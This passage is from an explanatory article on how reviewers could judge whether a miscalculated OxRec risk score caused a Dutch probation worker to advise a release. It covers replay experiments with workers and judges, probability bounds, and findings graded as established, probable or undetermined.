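### When the peers are a fair comparison

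These figures apply to the original worker only if the participants resemble her. The average for her colleagues will be too low if she usually followed the OxRec closely, and too high if she often overrode it. The reviewers could check how often her final judgement matched the score in earlier cases, compare that with her colleagues' rate, and recruit participants with a similar record to hers.

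The other main assumption is that the file records everything she noticed about the man, whom she had met and the participants have only read about. If he came across as calm and remorseful and she didn't write that down, she might have advised release with either score, and the replay would exaggerate the effect of the error. If he frightened her, the low score may have mattered more to her than to the participants. A recording of the interview would help, as would asking her, before she learns the replay's results, what she noticed about him.

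Reviewers can partly test both assumptions by looking at the group that sees the original score. Here 15 of 20 workers gave the same advice as she did. If only three had, the reviewers would know that she differed from the participants or had information they lacked, and they shouldn't use the bounds. But a match doesn't prove the assumptions hold, since people can give the same advice for different reasons.

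A replay also leaves out some of the pressure of the real decision, since participants know that nobody will go free because of what they write. This may make them more willing to advise release, but it isn't obvious whether it makes them rely on the score more or less.

Finally, the replay covers only the worker's advice. A spokeswoman for the Dutch Council for the Judiciary said in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering* that judges weigh all the facts and that probation advice is only one consideration. To find out whether the court would have refused release, the reviewers would need a second replay with judges. They would have to change the advice and the score together, because the software prints the OxRec result in the report. Suppose that 12 of 20 judges order release after favourable advice with the low score, and 6 of 20 after unfavourable advice with the medium one.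 The lower bound for the judge's decision is then 50%. If the two steps are independent, and the score affects the court only by changing the advice, the chance that the error led to the release could be as low as 0.53 × 0.50, or about 27%, even though the error probably changed the advice.

### Combining the evidence into graded findings

Reviewers can learn about the original worker herself from records and interviews, but not from the replay. Suppose the software kept a draft from the day before she completed the OxRec, in which she had rated the man's risk as medium. Three minutes after the score appeared, she entered a final rating of low.

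The draft makes it more likely that her advice depended on the score. As an illustration, the replay gives a starting probability of 53%, or odds of about 1.14 to 1. If such a draft is three times as common among workers whose advice depended on the score as among the other workers who advised release, the odds rise to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. If the draft had already said "low", and such drafts were three times as common among the others, the probability would fall to 28%. The factor of three is invented, and in a real review it would be a guess. The reviewers could get a better figure by asking participants for a first rating before showing them the score, then looking at those who also started from "medium". Giving a first rating might change how participants respond to the score, so the reviewers should use a separate group for this.

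A precise percentage would suggest more certainty than such evidence can support, so it seems better to report findings in three grades:

- **Established:** reliable records show it, and no reasonable alternative is left.
- **Probable:** different kinds of evidence point the same way, and the alternatives are possible but less likely.
- **Undetermined:** the evidence fits more than one answer, or there isn't enough of it.

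The grade belongs to each claim separately. In the invented case, the findings might be these:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The software showed 26% when the correct figure was 33% | The stored answers, recalculated with both versions of the formula | Established |
| The result was on her screen before she gave her final rating | System log, and her own account | Established |
| The score led her to lower her rating from medium to low | The draft, the three-minute gap, and her unprompted statement that the result reassured her | Probable |
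| With the correct score, she would have advised against release | The replay, the draft, and a record of similar cases in which she advised against releasing people rated medium | Probable |
| The court would then have refused release | A ruling that mentions the advice among several reasons, and no replay with judges | Undetermined |
| If the court had refused, he would have been in prison on the day of the killing | The end date of his sentence | Established |

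The fourth claim is graded "probable" because the replay, the draft and her earlier cases all support it. The replay alone would not justify that grade, since the confidence interval for the lower bound begins at 11%. If the draft were missing and she remembered nothing, the right grade would be "undetermined", even with the same replay.

Evidence may also conflict. She might say that the score made no difference and that a phone call with the prison changed her mind. Checking the prison's phone records and notes could then be more informative than adding another 40 participants. If they show a call between the draft and the final rating, the third and fourth claims become "undetermined", because either the call or the score could explain the change. If there was no such call, she has probably misremembered, and the review should report her account alongside the records.

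### Cause without fault

"With the correct score, she would probably have advised against release" is a statement about cause. Whether she *should* have given more weight to her own first rating is a separate question, which depends on her training, her instructions and what she could have known about the fault. In 2023, she could not have known that the formulas were the wrong way round, and her employer was telling her to take the result seriously.

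Several things can each be necessary for the same decision, so the probability of necessity is not a share of the blame. A figure of 60% doesn't make the software 60% responsible and the worker 40%. If she would have kept her medium rating without the training podcast, the podcast was as much a cause as the swapped formulas, and each could have a probability of 60% or more.

A replay is useful to a no-fault review because it can test other conditions in the same way as the score. The reviewers could add a third group of 20 workers who record their own rating before they see the wrong score, "26%, low". If only 9 of them advised release, compared with 15 in the group that saw the score straight away, the probation service would have some evidence that changing the order of two screens limits the harm done by the next wrong score, though the evidence would still be weak with groups this small.
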